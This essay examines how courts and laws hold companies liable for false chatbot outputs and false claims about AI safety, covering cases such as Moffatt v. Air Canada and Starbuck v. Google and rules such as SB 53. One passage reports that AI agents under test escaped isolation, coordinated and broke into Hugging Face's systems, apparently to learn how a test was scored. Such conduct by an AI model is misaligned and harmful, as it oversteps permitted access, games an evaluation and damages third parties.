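A buyer may not be able to find out how a dealer's chatbot was trained, but she can still ask what the dealer or the developer would lose if it gave her a false answer. Courts have begun to settle that question, mostly by applying old law on careless advice and defamation. Companies' claims about their own systems, such as that a model is safe for children, fall under different laws and are harder for outsiders to check.

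### A refund promised by a chatbot

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the airline did not accept applications after travel, and it refused Moffatt a refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Civil Resolution Tribunal, 2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for the chatbot's answer.

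The tribunal treated this as negligent misrepresentation, which does not require intent to deceive. A customer has to show that the company owed him a duty of care, that it carelessly gave him untrue or misleading information, and that he reasonably relied on the information and lost money.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". If he had accepted this argument, only the chatbot would have been answerable for the mistake, and it had nothing that a penalty could take away.

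The chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy, so Moffatt could have discovered the mistake. But Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a company's website against another.

The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars. The difference between what Moffatt paid and the reduced fares made up 650.88 dollars of this, and the rest was interest and the tribunal's fee. If we treat the fare difference as the airline's gain from the wrong answer, the airline keeps 650.88 dollars when a misled customer does nothing and ends up 161.14 dollars worse off when one wins a claim. By the deterrence condition, such answers become unprofitable only if more than four in five misled customers bring successful claims. Few people would pursue such a small sum for over a year, as Moffatt did.

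This leaves out the airline's staff time and the bad publicity, and correcting one sentence about refunds costs very little. In February 2023, a year before the decision, an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading and told Moffatt the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

### A journalist who did not believe the answer

In Moffatt's case, the person who was misled brought the claim. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, it was the person the false statement was about.

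In 2023, a journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group on whose board he sat. ChatGPT first said it could not open the link. After more prompts, it produced a summary in which Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl found within about an hour and a half that this was false and never published it, ABA Journal reported.

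Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for the company without a trial. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the court's reasoning at length. The court held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the summary as fact. He had seen repeated warnings about errors, he knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes made things up, and the lawsuit being summarized was more recent than the model's information.

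The court also found no fault on OpenAI's part. Walters had offered no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done differently. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing it would make mistakes, but the court replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it was. As a public figure, Walters also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. OpenAI's expert testified that the company's efforts to prevent such errors led the industry, and Walters did not challenge this.

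Finally, Walters admitted that the statement had not harmed him. He could not get punitive damages either, because he had not first asked for a correction, as Georgia law required, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025).

Walters's case was too weak to settle much. Riehl's caution was a large part of OpenAI's defence, and Walters would have had a much better claim if a reader had believed the summary and repeated it. The ruling on negligence may matter more for future cases. Eric Goldman, a law professor, points out that OpenAI is prominent enough to essentially set the industry standard by which courts would judge it. If every company spends too little on accuracy, a court that compares them only with one another will find that they all took reasonable care. A plaintiff might do better with an expert who could name an inexpensive safeguard that the company had left out.

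Defamation law is also limited to statements that damage somebody's reputation, so a reader who gets a wrong drug dose from a chatbot would need a different kind of claim, perhaps one like Moffatt's.

### Warnings and links as a defence

According to Eric Goldman's blog, suits of this kind cannot succeed if a warning about errors is enough to defeat a claim. A general warning costs a company almost nothing, and it doesn't help readers tell true answers from false ones because it appears beside both. If it also removes any risk of liability, the answers are close to cheap talk, at least in court.

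Google has relied on such warnings in a case about AI Overviews, the summaries it places above its search results. The author James Keene alleges that in 2025 they said he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. In January 2026 Google told the court that, given the disclaimers, ordinary users would not think AI Overviews conveyed facts, according to *Google* (2026), a report by Mealey's. The judge let part of the case continue in September. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that the judge considered it disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared at all.

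A Munich court, by contrast, rejected this kind of defence in June 2026. Google's AI Overviews had linked two publishing companies to scams and subscription traps, apparently by confusing them with other businesses. Google argued that users could check the linked sources and knew not to trust AI blindly. According to ABP Live's *German Court Holds Google Responsible For Fake AI Responses*, the court replied that the summary was a self-contained statement and gave readers no sign that it was unreliable. Semafor's *German court rules on Google AI liability* reports the court's reasoning that the summaries would be pointless if people had to check every answer.

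German law protects search engines that merely list other people's pages. A German court decided that this protection does not cover Google's AI Overviews, because they combine and evaluate sources to make new statements of Google's own. Engadget's *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* cites a study in which the linked sources failed to support 56 percent of the correct answers, so even a reader who follows the links may be unable to check the answer.

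The court issued a temporary injunction and ordered Google to pay 80 percent of the legal costs. Google said it would appeal. The injunction forbids Google from repeating the false claims about these two companies, so it affects other errors mainly by showing that others could sue and win.

American courts may also become less willing to accept warnings as a defence. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, argues that as people trust AI more, it will be harder to claim that a reasonable user would not take its answers as fact. A company that advertises its assistant as a reliable source of information would then struggle to convince a court that nobody should have relied on it.

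A more specific warning would deserve more weight. Suppose 10 answers in 100 are false, and a company puts a warning on the 20 with the lowest confidence scores. If those include 8 of the false ones, only 2 of the other 80 are false, and readers know which answers to check. Courts could encourage such warnings by reducing a company's liability only for the answers it flagged.

### What the company knew

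Actual malice is hard to prove when software generated the statement. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Delaware Superior Court, 2026), the court explains that a public figure must ultimately show that the people in the organisation responsible for the publication knew it was false or were reckless about whether it was true. When software writes millions of answers a day, probably no employee has read any particular one.

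A rule that punishes only known falsehoods may also discourage a company from looking for them, just as a website that fines only proven lies gives the bicycle seller a reason not to look for his receipt. Once the person concerned complains, however, the company can no longer claim that it did not know.

Robby Starbuck, a conservative commentator, alleges that he told Google publicly in December 2023 and February 2024 that its AI was producing falsehoods about him, and that he wrote to the company on 31 July and 12 August 2025. His suit lists 22 statements from the following weeks, starting on 14 August. They include claims that he committed sexual assault, had a criminal conviction, and abused an ex-wife who does not exist. Google does not contend that any of them are true.

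In July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the case. She reasoned that the letters might have identified the same falsehoods and that the people responsible might have read them and done nothing, but she did not find that this had happened. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026) notes that at this stage a plaintiff's version of the facts only has to be conceivable in Delaware, but must be plausible in federal court. Starbuck will later need clear and convincing evidence.

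Some of Starbuck's evidence came from Google's AI. He says it generated statements that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and that it was deliberately biased against people whose politics Google's executives disliked. Google objected that he could not call the system a habitual source of falsehoods and then rely on its statements. Adams allowed both statements for now because they might be accurate. They are still very weak evidence, because a system that makes up criminal convictions could just as easily make up a number of users. In *Mata v. Avianca*, ChatGPT similarly confirmed a case it had made up.

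Complaints only help people who know what a system has written about them. Tedone points out that users with similar prompts can get considerably different answers, so someone may lose a job over a falsehood he never sees. A correction also may not last. Keene alleges that he complained in May 2025 and that Google privately apologised, but his amended complaint lists further statements up to September 2026. By then, a description of him as a "former drug-dealing kingpin", which he also denies, had replaced the claims about murders. If these allegations are true, Google would have needed to do more than block the original sentence.

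### A standard for negligent falsehoods

In *Truthful AI* (2021), Evans, Cotton-Barratt, Finnveden and colleagues proposed requiring AI systems to avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have recognised this. The standard would not depend on what anyone at the company knew. The chatbot's answer about bereavement fares would probably count as a negligent falsehood, since the correct policy was on the same website. A weather forecast based on the best available data would not count, even if it turned out wrong.

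Some institutions would test systems before release, and others would judge what the systems say afterwards. This would help where lawsuits do not, because a testing body could ask a chatbot thousands of questions about drug doses without waiting for somebody to be harmed, and it could raise the standard as systems improved.

Evans and colleagues acknowledge that political interests could capture such a body and use it for censorship or propaganda. If a government published misleading unemployment figures and also appointed the people who decide what counts as false, those appointees could penalise any model whose answers contradicted the figures, and companies would train their models to repeat the figures. Since millions of people may use the same few models, this could do more damage than pressure on a single newspaper. The companies could also capture the body, for example by funding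 it and threatening to move their business to a more lenient one.

A narrower version would be safer. If a body judged only whether quotations were accurate, whether citations existed and whether a chatbot had correctly described its company's refund policy, it would have little opportunity to censor anyone. It would miss many important falsehoods but cover several kinds that have already caused trouble in court.

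### What companies say about their systems

A listener may also rely on a company's claims about its model, and consumer law already punishes some false ones. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the attorneys general of eight American states filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. The states accuse OpenAI of advertising ChatGPT as safe even though its design put children and other vulnerable people in serious danger, according to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026). No court has yet decided whether this is true.

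Newer laws focus on the most powerful models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of these models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. A risk is catastrophic, roughly, if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and may not misrepresent whether they follow it. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

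The law exempts a statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. Because good faith alone is not a defence, a company has a reason to find out whether its reassurances are true, which the law on perjury does not give a witness.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, lets the state's attorney general sue large developers that make false statements or fail to file required reports. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models for giving it incorrect or misleading information, among other breaches.

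The table compares the maximum fines for an imaginary developer with revenue of 40 billion dollars a year.

| Law | Maximum fine | Share of annual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.0025% |
| New York RAISE Act | $3 million for a repeated violation | 0.0075% |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 3% |

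The developer earns a million dollars in about 13 minutes. Suppose a misleading statement about risk lets it release a model a month early and earn an extra 100 million dollars, which it keeps even if the state finds out. A fine of one million dollars would not deter it even if detection were certain. A fine of 3 percent of its annual revenue, or 1.2 billion dollars, would be enough if the chance of detection were above about 8 percent.

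A million-dollar fine is a larger share of revenue for a company with revenue just over 500 million dollars, but still only 0.2 percent. For the largest developers, the American fines probably matter mainly because a state's lawsuit would make the false statement public. Customers, investors and other regulators could then cause the developer further losses.

### Who examines a company's account

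A company's claim about its safety tests is much harder to check than one about its refund policy, because the evidence is usually inside the company. SB 53 does not require an independent audit, but it does protect certain employees who report serious dangers or violations. These employees may be the most likely to know that a public statement is false. However, they may still lose friends and future work in a small industry if they speak up, so it would be unwise to count on them to do so.

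Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. An audit increases the chance that somebody will notice a false statement. But pollution audits in Gujarat became reliable only after factories stopped choosing and paying their own auditors and somebody re-checked a sample of the work. An AI developer has the same reason to prefer a lenient auditor. Because there are only a handful of large developers, an auditor could also lose much of its income by displeasing one.

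The companies have also made voluntary promises. In September 2026, six technology companies signed an accord with the White House that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is not legally enforceable, so a company that broke it would face only damage to its reputation. That same month, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same.

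An evaluator inside a company could see failed tests and internal disagreements that never reach a published report. However, a company that grants access voluntarily can also end it, which gives an evaluator who hopes to return a reason to soften criticism. The public would have more reason to trust the evaluators if someone other than the company chose and paid them, and if they could publish their findings without the company's permission.

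In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident received outside scrutiny in August, when METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

This account did not depend entirely on OpenAI's honesty. Hugging Face, the victim, had its own evidence and no reason to protect OpenAI, and it had disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. But outsiders ordinarily have to rely on a company for records of what agents wrote to one another during its tests. An investigator can use such records to test the company's interpretation but may not notice if some are missing.

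The agents' purpose is even harder to establish. METR inferred from their behaviour and written reasoning that the attack seemed aimed mainly at understanding how the test's scoring worked, not at stealing the answers. But the written reasoning may not reveal everything that influenced what the agents did.

Most false statements about AI systems have no victim like Hugging Face. If a company exaggerates how carefully it tested a model and nothing goes wrong, nobody outside the company has a particular reason to investigate.

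### When one model replaces another

A leading developer could lose far more from customers' distrust than from the American fines. Like the shop that sells bicycles every month, it should be honest if lying would lose it more in future trade than it would gain. But developers replace their models often, and it is not obvious how much of one model's reputation should carry over to the next.

A company's good record is only modest evidence that its new model is accurate, because the company may have changed the training. The record is better evidence about the company itself, which still has the same reputation to protect and perhaps many of the same staff. A reader can therefore take the record as a reason to think the company cares about errors, and still test the new model before relying on it.

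Companies may also want to leave a bad record behind. Starbuck's first complaints concerned Bard, a chatbot that Google combined with its newer Gemini in February 2024 under the Gemini name. Adams declined to disregard these complaints about the earlier product, writing in the Delaware Superior Court's opinion that the two chatbots might be less separate than Google wished to convey. If other courts agree, a company won't be able to escape what it learned about an old model's falsehoods by giving the next model a different name.

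Customers can similarly hold a model's errors against the company that released it. Suppose a company releases a new model every six months, and customers need four months to notice that a model is unreliable. If they judge each model separately, they avoid a bad one for only two months before trying its replacement. If they judge the company instead, they may stay away for years, which gives the company much more reason to make the first model reliable.
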